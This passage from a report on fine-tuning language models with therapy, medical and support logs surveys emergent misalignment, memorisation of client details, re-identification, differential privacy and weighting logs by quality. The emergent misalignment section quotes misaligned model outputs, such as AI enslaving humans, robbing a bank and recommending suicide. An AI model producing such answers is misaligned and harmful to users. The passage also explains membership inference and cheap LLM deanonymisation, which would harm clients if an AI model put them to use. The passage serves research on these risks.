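Baldo and colleagues describe these differences without judging which behaviour is better, and the human therapists had the advantage of seeing and hearing their clients. If the clinicians' balance is better, fine-tuning on their sessions could correct the excess of questions but lower the model's performance elsewhere, as it did with Qwen3-4B. The balance might also be corrected without imitation. When Baldo and colleagues set up the ten types of reply as tools, so that the model had to choose one before writing,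 the average difference from the human clinicians roughly halved. Putting the same list in the prompt had little effect.

### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

A model fine-tuned on poor advice about one subject can also become worse on subjects the fine-tuning data didn't cover. Betley and colleagues found this effect, which they called *emergent misalignment*, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. When they asked the model eight ordinary questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning malicious or otherwise contrary to human interests. Some included the claim that AI should enslave humans.

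In a control experiment, users asked for insecure code to use in a security class, and the model was trained on answers containing similar code. It learned to write insecure code but did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone did not cause the broad misalignment. The model seems to have learned from the apparent motive as well as the flaw, because an unexplained security hole looks like an attempt to harm the user and one requested for a class does not.

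Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with bad medical advice and with reckless advice on money and extreme sports. The medical set contained 7,049 harmful answers to health questions, with a matching set of good answers. According to Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, Turner's team got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion weights, while 99% of its answers remained coherent. Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single matrix, the smallest possible, could cause misalignment.

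OpenAI's own experiments covered eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and gave each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. The team then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies with 44 prompts. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first.

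Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. This matters for practitioner logs because an experienced professional's bad advice usually sounds reasonable. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which were counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

To explain the spread, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced the misalignment. They argue that a general model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad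 answers favours a harmful one because imitating it makes those answers easier to predict. The model then behaves badly on other subjects too, because that character does.

### How much bad advice it takes

OpenAI's team also mixed good and bad answers in different proportions, with 6,000 answers in total each time. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong health advice, whereas insecure code had to make up 75% before misalignment appeared. Neither figure is a safe limit, because deliberate attacks on training data have succeeded with far smaller shares. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the answers were bad, although the model still passed every behavioural test.

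The 25% figure is close to the share of antibiotic prescriptions that were unnecessary, but we can't predict from the proportions alone whether a medical archive would cause the same damage. A needless antibiotic from a well-meaning doctor is a different kind of fault from an answer written to mislead, and the rest of the conversation shows the doctor trying to help.

More recent experiments have reproduced emergent misalignment, but its strength varied widely. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time originally and more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), which used the larger Qwen2.5-32B and Turner's medical examples among others, misaligned answers were infrequent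 but covered a wide range of subjects.

The damage also spreads unevenly. In the OLMo experiments, questions about safety and harm drew misaligned answers most often, followed by questions about the model's views and everyday relationships. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the harmful training to predict how well it would do on particular questions. The original model's weaknesses may therefore help determine where the damage appears, so two developers who train different models on the same logs could see different problems.

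Later work has cast doubt on some of the original claims. Wang and colleagues repaired a misaligned model with about 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first got a similar result with Qwen2.5-14B, which they had misaligned with risky financial advice. Training on 40 examples of sound advice seemed to repair the model, and more bad advice then had little effect. However, the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Practitioners' replies also vary widely in length, so a developer comparing the effects of good and bad logs would need to control for length too.

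### Ordinary faults and deliberate ones

In most of these experiments, a language model was told to write wrong answers, and nearly every answer in the set had the same kind of fault. In a log of real conversations, the faults are scattered. One therapist misses a warning sign late in the evening, another talks too much, and both give sensible replies the rest of the time. If Wang and colleagues' explanation is right, this should limit the spread, because a harmful character predicts a file of harmful advice well but predicts the replies of a tired and caring therapist poorly.

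There is also reason for caution, because bad text can cause misalignment even when it doesn't come from a model that someone told to be wrong. When OpenAI's team used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for its own incorrect answers, the model became misaligned as well. A log could also contain a concentrated fault if one careless practitioner handled most of the cases of a particular kind.

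Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on text written by people, which is closer to ordinary logs. One dataset contained 6,000 insecure functions from real software projects, another 5,039 poor answers to maths questions, and a third 1,876 question-and-answer pairs with problems such as a missing graph or content that broke OpenAI's rules. They compared these with sets of good human answers and secure code.

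Some of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers, but these models had also become incoherent, and the good datasets had nearly as bad an effect as the bad ones. After the team excluded models that were too incoherent, for every dataset fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The toxic persona feature was not very active. This looks like a different effect from emergent misalignment, and the faults in the human answers probably did not cause most of it.

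The unfamiliar style of human writing may cause the incoherence and misalignment. Training on the human answers produced less of both after GPT-4o had rewritten them, though its changes were so small that many were hard to notice. Google's rewriting of clinic visit transcripts for AMIE may have had the same benefit, whatever its effect on the medical content.

An incoherent model can still be dangerous in ordinary ways. One copy, trained only on harmless Python functions, correctly warned a user whose pan of oil was on fire not to use water, but it also suggested flour, which can catch fire.

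The result is only partly reassuring, because none of the datasets contained professional conversations, and an error in a maths solution does not hurt a reader the way bad medical advice can. The models also became incoherent within five to ten training steps, so those that passed the coherence test may have had very little training. Wang and colleagues do not rule out true emergent misalignment from human data, especially if the data is more clearly malicious. Huang and colleagues did train a model on real therapists' turns, but they scored it on therapy skills, not on unrelated questions.

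The starting model matters too. OpenAI keeps a version of GPT-4o for internal tests that was not trained to refuse harmful requests. A therapy company might want a similar model, since one that refuses to discuss suicide is of little use to a suicidal client. Before any fine-tuning, OpenAI's version gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and about half of those recommended suicide to someone who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data made misaligned answers up to three times as common, mostly by increasing the kinds it already gave.

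## Client details that survive in the model

A model trained on practitioner logs can also reproduce what clients said. This can happen through *memorisation*, in which a model stores particular training text and may later repeat it. If the text came from a therapy session, a stranger using the model could read something that the client told only a therapist.

Suppose a company removes names, places and dates from its therapy transcripts before training. In one invented transcript, a client says, "After my brother [NAME] drowned at the [PLACE] regatta, I gave up rowing and took over his cheese shop." The model trains on the therapist's later reply, "You started drinking again the week you reopened the shop. What was that week like?"

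It might then repeat one of these sentences word for word to another user. A neighbour who knows about the regatta and the shop could type in those details, and the model could add the drinking. Someone who has a copy of the client's message, such as a former husband, could also test whether the model predicts its wording unusually well. This test, called *membership inference*, reveals no new text, but it does reveal that she was a client, which discloses her addiction if the company treats nothing else.

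The loss mask gives client details limited protection, because therapists often repeat what clients tell them, and the model can learn to connect a detail in the input with the reply that followed. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on medical cases, each with a made-up patient identifier in the input, and applied the loss only to the diagnosis. When they later removed the case and left the identifier, they found signs that the models had memorised which patient had which diagnosis.

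### Measurements on fine-tuned models

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2 could reproduce passages of its training data, including people's contact details, in response to ordinary prompts. Fine-tuning uses far less data than the huge amount of web text GPT-2 was trained on, and often goes through it several times, which gives a model more opportunity to memorize each record.

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights to diagnose patients. They used 10,000 hospital records from Yale that they deliberately left identifiable. Given the first 50 tokens of a record, the model copied at least 30 consecutive tokens from the rest of it in 2.3% of outputs, compared with none before fine-tuning. Given 500 tokens, it did so in 28.2%, compared with 7.2% before.

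Across 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 3,192 protected details, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. Stopping training early would have helped only a little. In a related medical model, copying had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnoses kept getting more accurate until the seventh.

How much a model reveals also depends on what the user already knows. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued the general training of a Qwen model on 378,035 identifiable notes from family doctors. Prompts with public facts, such as a patient's age and occupation, drew out almost nothing. But when prompts included a name, birth date and a few appointment details, which a relative or a billing clerk might have, 95.9% of outputs contained text copied from that patient's notes. The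 outputs could also be used to distinguish a patient who had had an abortion from one who had not 91% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

About 36% of the matching text was template wording, such as standard lists of symptoms the patient did not have, so counting every copied word overstates the harm. The training also differed from supervised fine-tuning because the model learned to predict whole notes. Published measurements on therapy transcripts are hard to find. These transcripts contain fewer stock phrases than doctors' notes but more personal stories, so the rate of copying could be higher or lower.

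The fine-tuning method makes a large difference to how much of the training text can be detected in a model or copied by it. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, tested whether they could tell which news articles a model had been fine-tuned on, allowing 1% false alarms. They detected 99.0% of the training articles after updating all the weights of Llama 2, but only 17.6% after using LoRA. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found a similar gap in copying. When they repeated each scientific paper 20 times in the training data, more than half the outputs of a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 paraphrased the papers, while LoRA kept copying close to zero.

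SonderMind uses LoRA, which should reduce its risk but doesn't remove it. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on German hospital reports with a version of LoRA. Patients' names appeared in the input but not in the answers the models had to write. In one test, a small Llama model produced names from the dataset about five times as often after fine-tuning as before, but it matched names to the right passages no more often. Models with 8 to 12 billion weights showed no consistent increase.

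### Why small and unusual datasets are riskier

A model first learns what its training examples have in common. If training continues, it can lower the loss further only by learning what is specific to each example. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found more memorisation in smaller datasets, where each example accounts for a larger share of the updates.

The researchers also hid a few examples with random four-digit answers among ordinary ones. The model could get these answers right only by memorising them. It memorised them far more strongly when they made up 1% of the data than when it trained on them alone. Developers usually stop training when the loss on held-out data stops falling, and the ordinary examples kept that loss falling for several extra passes, each of which gave the model another chance to memorise the random answers. A falling held-out loss is therefore no evidence that clients'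 details are safe from memorisation.

Therapy datasets are often small and contain much material about each person. The review *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (2025) warns that small mental health datasets have a higher proportion of rare records. *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (2025) used 77 therapy sessions from only six clients. A client may return to the same death or divorce in every session, so the training data would contain many versions of one story.

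But repetition doesn't always predict what a model will reveal. Szep and colleagues found that the number of times a name appeared in their hospital reports explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. They suspect that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more.

### Identifying someone without a name

The cheese shop transcript contains no names, but a few facts can be enough to identify the client. If one adult in 2,000 has lost a sibling to drowning and one in 10,000 runs a cheese shop, and the two facts are unrelated, about three people in a country of 60 million adults fit both. The regatta would probably narrow the three to one, and a local newspaper may have named her brother.

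Language models make this kind of search cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed direct identifiers from summaries of posts by 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. A model with web search correctly identified 226 of the users (67%) for $1 to $4 each. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. The users had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to find than people trying to stay anonymous.

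Anthropic's public collection of 1,250 anonymised interviews about people's use of AI is closer to a practitioner log. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, matched 43 of the interviews (3.4%) to real people. Lermen and colleagues looked only at 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and they judged that their system had identified nine (27%). Neither team had an official list of names to check its matches against. The higher rate among the scientists suggests that the risk is concentrated among people with distinctive public work.

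Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds and replaces names, dates and similar identifiers, can leave enough detail in a transcript to identify the speaker. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) used it on transcripts of therapy recordings. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested it on 53 of Anthropic's interviews, all chosen because someone could already identify the speaker. After Presidio had run, three language models could still identify between 26 and 40 of the speakers. A method that also rewrote revealing context reduced this to between zero and seven, while keeping 72–76% of the information a researcher might want.

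Wen and Li replaced names in synthetic interviews based on people with a public web presence. At least one model still identified 85.3% of a sample that models had identified before. Both tests used interviews that were already identifiable, so the rates would be lower for ordinary transcripts. Most therapy clients have also left fewer public traces than a published scientist, but a neighbour could recognise a client from the remaining details without searching the web.

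Automatic tools can miss standard identifiers too. In the Yale study, reviewers checked 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with patients' records and found 30 protected details that the detection software had missed. Most were minor, since 23 were the patient's gender. The reviewers also found 98 sensitive details outside the standard categories, including family relationships and histories of drug or alcohol use. These counts don't give a miss rate because they leave out the details the software caught in the same outputs.

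Changing a client's life story can anonymise it better than deleting words from it. In *Anonpsy*, Lim and Kim (2026) turned published psychiatric cases into diagrams of symptoms, events and treatments, changed the personal circumstances and had a model write new accounts. Five psychiatrists compared ten of these with the originals and rated the risk of recognising the patient at 1.54 out of 5, against 2.80 for a model's ordinary rewrites. In a separate test, psychiatrists could diagnose the rewritten cases about as well as the originals. One case remained recognisable because the patient had a rare diagnosis, which the method was designed to preserve.

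### SonderMind's five steps

SonderMind removes much more than names. Reed and Clarke write, "We don't train on transcripts," and list the steps that each session goes through. They do not give an example, but the steps might change the cheese shop session like this:

1. **De-identify.** Remove the names, the place and the date.
2. **Clean.** Correct and tidy the transcript.
3. **Obscure.** Make revealing details vaguer, so that "drowned at the regatta" becomes "died suddenly".
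4. **Substitute.** Replace the remaining personal details with stand-ins, such as an invented name for the brother.
5. **Reduce.** Keep only the therapeutic moves: "Client reports a relapse after a bereavement. Therapist connects it to a recent event and asks an open question."

A model can't repeat the sentence about the regatta if it never trained on it, but the summary also loses the therapist's wording and any pause before the question. A written summary can preserve only the part of a therapist's skill that a person or program managed to describe. Reed and Clarke acknowledge that removing too little could let private details into the model's weights, while removing too much leaves nothing to learn.

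Reed and Clarke report that memorisation checks confirmed the model had absorbed no specifics. They publish neither the method nor the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the checks covered all the ways a model can reveal a client.

A customer service experiment offers some support for the general approach. *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026) compared training on 1,000 raw dialogues with training on synthetic dialogues generated from flowcharts of the service procedures. The model trained on raw dialogues often reproduced customers' preferences, such as price range and type of food, and the flowchart method reduced this. However, a therapy session is much harder to represent as a flowchart than a restaurant booking is.

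### Limiting what one record can change

The methods above depend on finding the private details in the text. *Differential privacy* instead limits how much one person's data can affect the trained model. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it if

$$P(M(D)\in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon}P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

for every set of possible outcomes $S$ and every pair of datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ by one protected unit. One dataset might include the client's session and the other might not. Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits how much more likely any outcome can be with the session than without it, and vice versa. Delta ($\delta$) is a small extra allowance, often 0.00001.

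With that delta and an epsilon of 1, a membership test with 1% false alarms can detect at most about 2.7% of the training records. At an epsilon of 6, $e^\varepsilon$ is about 403, and the guarantee allows almost perfect detection. Real tests may detect far fewer records than the guarantee allows, but a claim that a model is "differentially private" means little without the value of epsilon.

To provide the guarantee, the developer changes how the model learns from each example. Training normally calculates a gradient, $g_i$, which describes how changing each weight would affect the loss on example $i$. The developer sets a maximum length, $C$, and shrinks any longer gradient to fit:

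$$\bar g_i=g_i\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)$$

Clipping limits each example's influence by shrinking any gradient longer than a set limit. If the limit is 1 and an unusual transcript produces a gradient of length 8, clipping divides that gradient by 8. The training program then adds together the clipped gradients from a batch of examples, adds random noise to hide each example's remaining influence, and uses the result to update the weights.

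Unusual examples tend to have large gradients, so clipping gradients protects a client with an unusual detail, such as a cheese shop. But it may also weaken what the model learns from a rare conversation about suicide. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that a large gradient doesn't show whether an example contains something private or is just hard to learn.

### Protecting a message, a session or a client

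The guarantee covers only the unit of data the developer chooses. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) notes that earlier work usually protected one training example, although a user may contribute many. If a developer makes a separate example from each of a therapist's turns, a guarantee for one example covers only a small part of a session.

Protecting each session separately still leaves a regular client exposed, because the privacy loss adds up across sessions. In the study of six therapy clients, the most common number of sessions was 15. If each session has an epsilon of 1, the combined guarantee for 15 sessions has an epsilon of 15 and a larger delta. An epsilon of 15 allows some outcomes to become more than three million times as likely when the client's sessions are in the training data.

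To protect a client across all her sessions, the developer has to limit their combined influence on the model and add enough noise to hide them together. The 77 sessions come from only six clients, so noise that could hide any one client would overwhelm most of what the model could learn from the other five. Even then, the guarantee doesn't hide a fact that also appears in someone else's records, for example if the client's husband discusses her drinking with his own therapist.

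Studies differ widely on how much differential privacy reduces a model's quality. In *PrivMedChat* (2026), a study of medical dialogue, it raised perplexity from 19.95 to between 24 and 25. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Scores for similarity to the reference replies did not fall significantly.

The loss was greater in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025), which tested models on assigning diagnosis codes to clinical notes. The best private model scored 0.33 out of 1 at an epsilon of 6, while a model without privacy protection scored 0.52. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) found that more noise also reduced quality on a customer dataset. In Szep and colleagues' tests on hospital discharge reports, differential privacy cut the reproduction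 of names by more than 60%, but training was unstable.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues developed a more selective method. They split the data in half and train a reference model on one half. They then train the final model on the other half, penalising it for giving any token much more probability than the reference model does. Both models can learn how therapists respond to grief, because both halves contain grieving clients. A detail about one client, such as the cheese shop, appears in only one half. If it is in the final model's half, the penalty discourages that model from memorising it.

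On student essays and medical cases, this method brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of quality. It offers no formal guarantee, and the final model trains directly on only half the data. A developer using it on therapy logs would need to keep all of a client's sessions in the same half. Otherwise, the reference model could learn the client's story too, and the penalty would not prevent the final model from memorising it.

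## Selecting and weighting better practice

Developers can weight conversations by quality so that the model learns more from good ones than from poor ones. To do this, they need some sign of which conversations were good. The most direct sign is the client's outcome, such as whether a depression score fell or a customer's problem was solved. Experts or another language model can also rate the conversations. The cheapest option is to favour conversations by practitioners whom the employer already considers its best.

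Client outcomes can be judged in several ways. Fierce Healthcare describes a study of satisfaction, engagement and clinical outcomes in more than 160,000 text counselling sessions. These measures can conflict, as when patients are pleased to be prescribed antibiotics they don't need.

Ordinary fine-tuning counts every conversation equally. To favour some of them, the developer multiplies each conversation's term in the loss by a weight:

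$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \sum_t m_{i,t}\,\log P_\theta(x_{i,t} \mid x_{i,1}, \dots, x_{i,t-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of conversation $i$, and the rest is the usual masked loss. Filtering is the special case in which every weight is 1 (kept) or 0 (dropped). A weight of 3 has about the same effect as putting three copies of the conversation in the dataset, so very large weights could make a model more likely to memorise a client's details.

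### How a filter can remove good practice

Suppose a developer has 1,000 logs in which a client says that things have been getting worse. In 300 of them, the practitioner asks about risk. Outcomes are good in 80% of those 300 and in 50% of the other 700. Keeping only the logs with good outcomes leaves 240 with the question and 350 without it. The share of logs with the question rises from 30% to about 41%, and the model learns to ask more often than the average practitioner did.

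Now suppose practitioners ask the question mainly when a client seems to be in serious trouble, and such clients tend to do worse whatever the practitioner says. Outcomes are good in only 40% of the logs with the question, and still in 50% of the rest. The same filter keeps 120 logs with the question and 350 without it, so the share with the question falls from 30% to about 26%. The model learns to ask less often, even though asking may have helped.

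The client's difficulties affect both what the practitioner says and how things turn out, which is called *confounding*. Splitting the second set of logs by type of client shows how asking could be linked to better outcomes for each type and still look harmful overall.

| Clients | Good outcomes when the practitioner asked | Good outcomes when the practitioner did not ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In serious trouble | 80 of 250 (32%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
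| Others | 40 of 50 (80%) | 330 of 600 (55%) |
| All | 120 of 300 (40%) | 350 of 700 (50%) |

The totals are misleading because five-sixths of the clients whom practitioners asked were in serious trouble, compared with one-seventh of the rest.

The effect on the model depends on whether the client's words reveal the trouble. If they do, the model can learn a different habit for each type of client. The filter then raises the question's share in both groups, from 71% to 80% for clients in serious trouble and from 8% to 11% for the others. But it also discards 250 of the 350 conversations with clients in serious trouble, the ones the developer most needs to keep. If the therapist saw the trouble only in the client's face, the model can't distinguish the groups and learns the lower overall share.

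A developer who knows which clients were in trouble can adjust for this by weighting the filtered conversations to restore each group to its original size. The 100 remaining conversations with clients in serious trouble get a weight of 3.5 each, and the other 370 get about 1.76 each. The question then has 35% of the total weight, up from the original 30%.

A client's progress can also affect what the practitioner says. According to IEEE EMBS, an engineering society, researchers at the online therapy company ieso found in 2019 that clients improved more when sessions included praise from the therapist, talk about changes the client had noticed and planning for the future. The company used the results in a tool that scores every session for supervisors. But therapists have more to praise when a client is getting better. A model trained on the high-scoring sessions could learn to congratulate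 clients who are not improving.

### Fairer comparisons between practitioners

Adjustment can correct only for recorded differences between clients. Randomly assigning clients to practitioners also balances the unrecorded ones. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, relied on nearly random assignment at Crisis Text Line, where counsellors choose their shifts but the platform randomly assigns texters to them within each shift.

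Texters' problems vary with the time of day. About 28% of conversations involved suicidal thoughts at the morning peak, compared with 22% in the afternoon. The researchers therefore compared counsellors only within the same three-month period, day of the week and six-hour block, so that nobody looked better just for working easier hours.

Texters influence what counsellors say, even when the two are paired at random. Counsellors say "you're welcome" when texters thank them, and texters are more likely to say thanks when a conversation has gone well. Selecting conversations with good outcomes would therefore favour that phrase even though it didn't help anyone. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues measured each counsellor's habits in one set of conversations and the outcomes in another. They found that simpler comparisons often overestimated how much a habit affected outcomes.

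This approach is better for choosing practitioners than for choosing individual conversations. A developer could use it to find counsellors who tend to get good results, then give all their logs more weight. It needs many clients per practitioner. The analysis covered only the 4,861 counsellors who had each taken at least 80 conversations. A therapist who sees the same clients for months may have too few clients for this approach, and clinics seldom assign clients at random.

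Learning whether a particular reply helps would require varying that reply at random. A tutoring company could do this with the timing of hints, but a clinic could hardly choose at random which patients not to ask about suicide.

The outcomes may also be poor measures. Texters rated only 29% of the conversations, and 87% of those ratings were positive. A developer who kept only the positively rated conversations would discard about three-quarters of the archive, mostly because nobody had rated them. The platform also recorded whether a conversation closed properly or the texter stopped replying, but a texter may stop because their phone battery died.

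### An assistant trained on top agents' chats

The most detailed evidence on a model trained with these signals comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied an assistant that suggested replies to human support agents at a Fortune 500 company selling business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat.

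The supplier of the assistant studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT on a large set of support conversations, each labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. The supplier also marked conversations by agents whom the software company considered top performers. It then trained the model further to favour replies that showed empathy, gave suitable technical documentation and avoided unprofessional language. The paper gives no formula for how much extra influence the top performers had.

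The company gave each chat to whichever agent was available, without sorting by difficulty, so confounding by difficulty was probably a smaller problem here than in a clinic that sends its hardest cases to its best staff.

Agents gained access gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because the budget limited the number of licences and only two people could run the three-hour training session. The researchers used this staggered rollout to compare the change in each agent's performance after gaining access with the change in other agents' performance over the same months. The data covered 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 used the assistant.

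Managers decided who received the assistant first, which could have biased the comparison. The company had also run a small randomised pilot, in which the 22 agents given the assistant improved by similar amounts. The researchers could not identify the pilot's control group, so they compared those 22 with other colleagues.

With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour, mainly because they finished chats faster and handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved barely changed on average.

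The assistant mostly helped less skilled and newer agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth saw no gain, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

There were also signs that low-skilled agents had begun to write more like high-skilled ones. The researchers converted agents' messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The similarity between the two groups was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. This rise is substantial, since high-skilled agents' own messages from before and after they got the assistant had a similarity of only 0.67. The low-skilled agents changed their writing more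 than the high-skilled agents did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because a change in what customers asked about would also change the text.

Agents may have learned from the suggestions as well as copied them. When the assistant stopped working, agents who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than they had before they got it.

These results don't show how well the model would have done on its own, because it only advised people. Agents followed 38% of its suggestions on average and could ignore the bad ones, and it made no suggestion when it had too little relevant training data. The study also did not test a version trained on all agents' chats equally. It therefore can't show how much marking the top performers helped, since ordinary agents' replies might have been useful to a beginner too.

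Results may also differ at other companies. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI help improved agents' interactions with customers but not how often they resolved the underlying problem. The AI help also disrupted the work of top-performing agents.

Choosing logs by practitioner can become less useful over time. The supplier kept using top agents' conversations for training, but those agents followed more and more of the assistant's suggestions, even though it slightly lowered the quality of their work. Their newer logs would therefore contain more of the model's wording and less of the skill that made them top performers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline in the model during the study but warn that one could come later.

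### Learning who is reliable

An employer may not know who its best practitioners are. REALM, the method that Ghiasvand and colleagues tested on text labelling, estimates each annotator's reliability during training. It needs to know who supplied each label, but not which labels are correct. It assumes that

$$P(\text{annotator } i \text{ answers } y) = (1-\beta_i)\,\frac{1}{K} + \beta_i\, P_\theta(y \mid q)$$

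The left side is the probability that annotator $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $q$, which has $K$ possible answers. Beta ($\beta_i$) is the annotator's reliability, from 0 to 1. In this formula, the annotator answers as the model would with probability $\beta_i$ and otherwise guesses at random.

Training adjusts the model and the reliabilities together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. An annotator's $\beta$ ends up high if their answers fit the patterns the model has learned and low if their answers look random.

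This amounts to a weighted loss whose weights are learned during training. Suppose a question has four possible answers and an annotator chose one to which the model assigns a 5% probability. The label has about 64% of its normal influence on the model if the annotator's $\beta$ is 0.9, and about 2% if it is 0.1.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on text labelled by crowdworkers. On three datasets with both good and bad workers, it beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. In one test on detecting personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, it raised accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%. The researchers deliberately combined the most and least accurate workers, so the gain might be smaller with an ordinary group. On a fourth dataset, where the workers were about equally good, REALM made almost no difference. With simulated annotators, it beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152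 of 162 set-ups.

However, REALM works only for tasks with a fixed set of answers, because "guessing at random" has no clear meaning when a therapist can write anything. The tests also used only models with up to 780 million weights, which are tiny by current standards.

A developer could use REALM indirectly, for example when training a model on several supervisors' labels to sort practitioners' replies into types. Labels with only two options, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", would be a poor choice because they make reliability hardest to estimate. In one test with two options, REALM estimated the reliability of an annotator who was right 90% of the time at 0.28.

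It also gives each person a single score within a task, although a therapist may be excellent with grief and poor with addiction. If nearly all annotators make the same mistake, the model will probably learn it and treat the few who are right as unreliable.

### How far to trust ratings

Ratings avoid some of these problems, but experts may disagree about what is good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same instructions and scoring guide to rate 360 replies that general models had written to invented messages about mental health. Across eight aspects of the replies, the psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

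Some of the psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the disagreement. In interviews, each explained a coherent approach to care, but they differed in whether they gave priority to safety, to keeping the person engaged or to the person's culture.

Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that may match nobody's approach. A developer could instead choose one approach openly and select logs that follow it.

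Agreement was better in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, in which supervisors used a 60-item checklist to assess full sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for people with serious mental illness. One item, for example, was whether the therapist set an agenda. Cohen's kappa was 0.71 for the ten sessions that two supervisors both rated. The two studies used different measures of agreement, but it is probably easier to agree on whether a therapist set an agenda than on whether a reply is safe.

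Language models agreed less well with the supervisors. The researchers' preferred set-up had a kappa of 0.46, and the highest kappa for any model was 0.50. When passed and failed items counted equally, the preferred set-up was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Another model consistently scored therapists too high. When it scored before giving reasons, it credited them with 24 to 28 percentage points more of the checklist than the researchers' corrected estimate did. This bias would matter little to a developer who keeps the highest-scoring tenth of sessions, but it would let many poor sessions past a fixed pass mark.

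Raters agree less on some skills than on others. Huang and colleagues had two CBT practitioners rate conversations between language models and simulated patients. Their agreement was 0.72 for pacing and 0.70 for homework, but only 0.23 for guided discovery, or helping clients reach their own conclusions. The team therefore left guided discovery out of the score it used for training. Guided discovery is the sort of tacit skill that developers hope to get from logs, so selecting by ratings may favour the skills that are easiest to see. On the remaining skills, the best model judge's scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.56.

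Both studies measured *fidelity*, meaning how closely and skilfully a therapist follows a particular treatment. A therapist can score badly on a CBT scale and still help the client. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* also applied its model judge to a trial that compared CBT with supportive conversation, and the supportive sessions scored clearly lower on four of five CBT skills. A CBT scale should give that result, but a developer who filtered by these scores would discard supportive sessions that had helped clients.

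High fidelity may not predict better results within one treatment. In 2010 Webb, DeRubeis and Barber pooled earlier studies and found almost no correlation between how much clients improved and either how closely therapists followed a treatment or how well they delivered it.

A high fidelity score does not mean that a session was safe. Huang and colleagues added separate labels for failures such as missing a crisis or giving medical advice. A transcript leaves out the therapist's tone of voice, which can make the same words sound warm or impatient.

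### Labelling poor examples instead of deleting them

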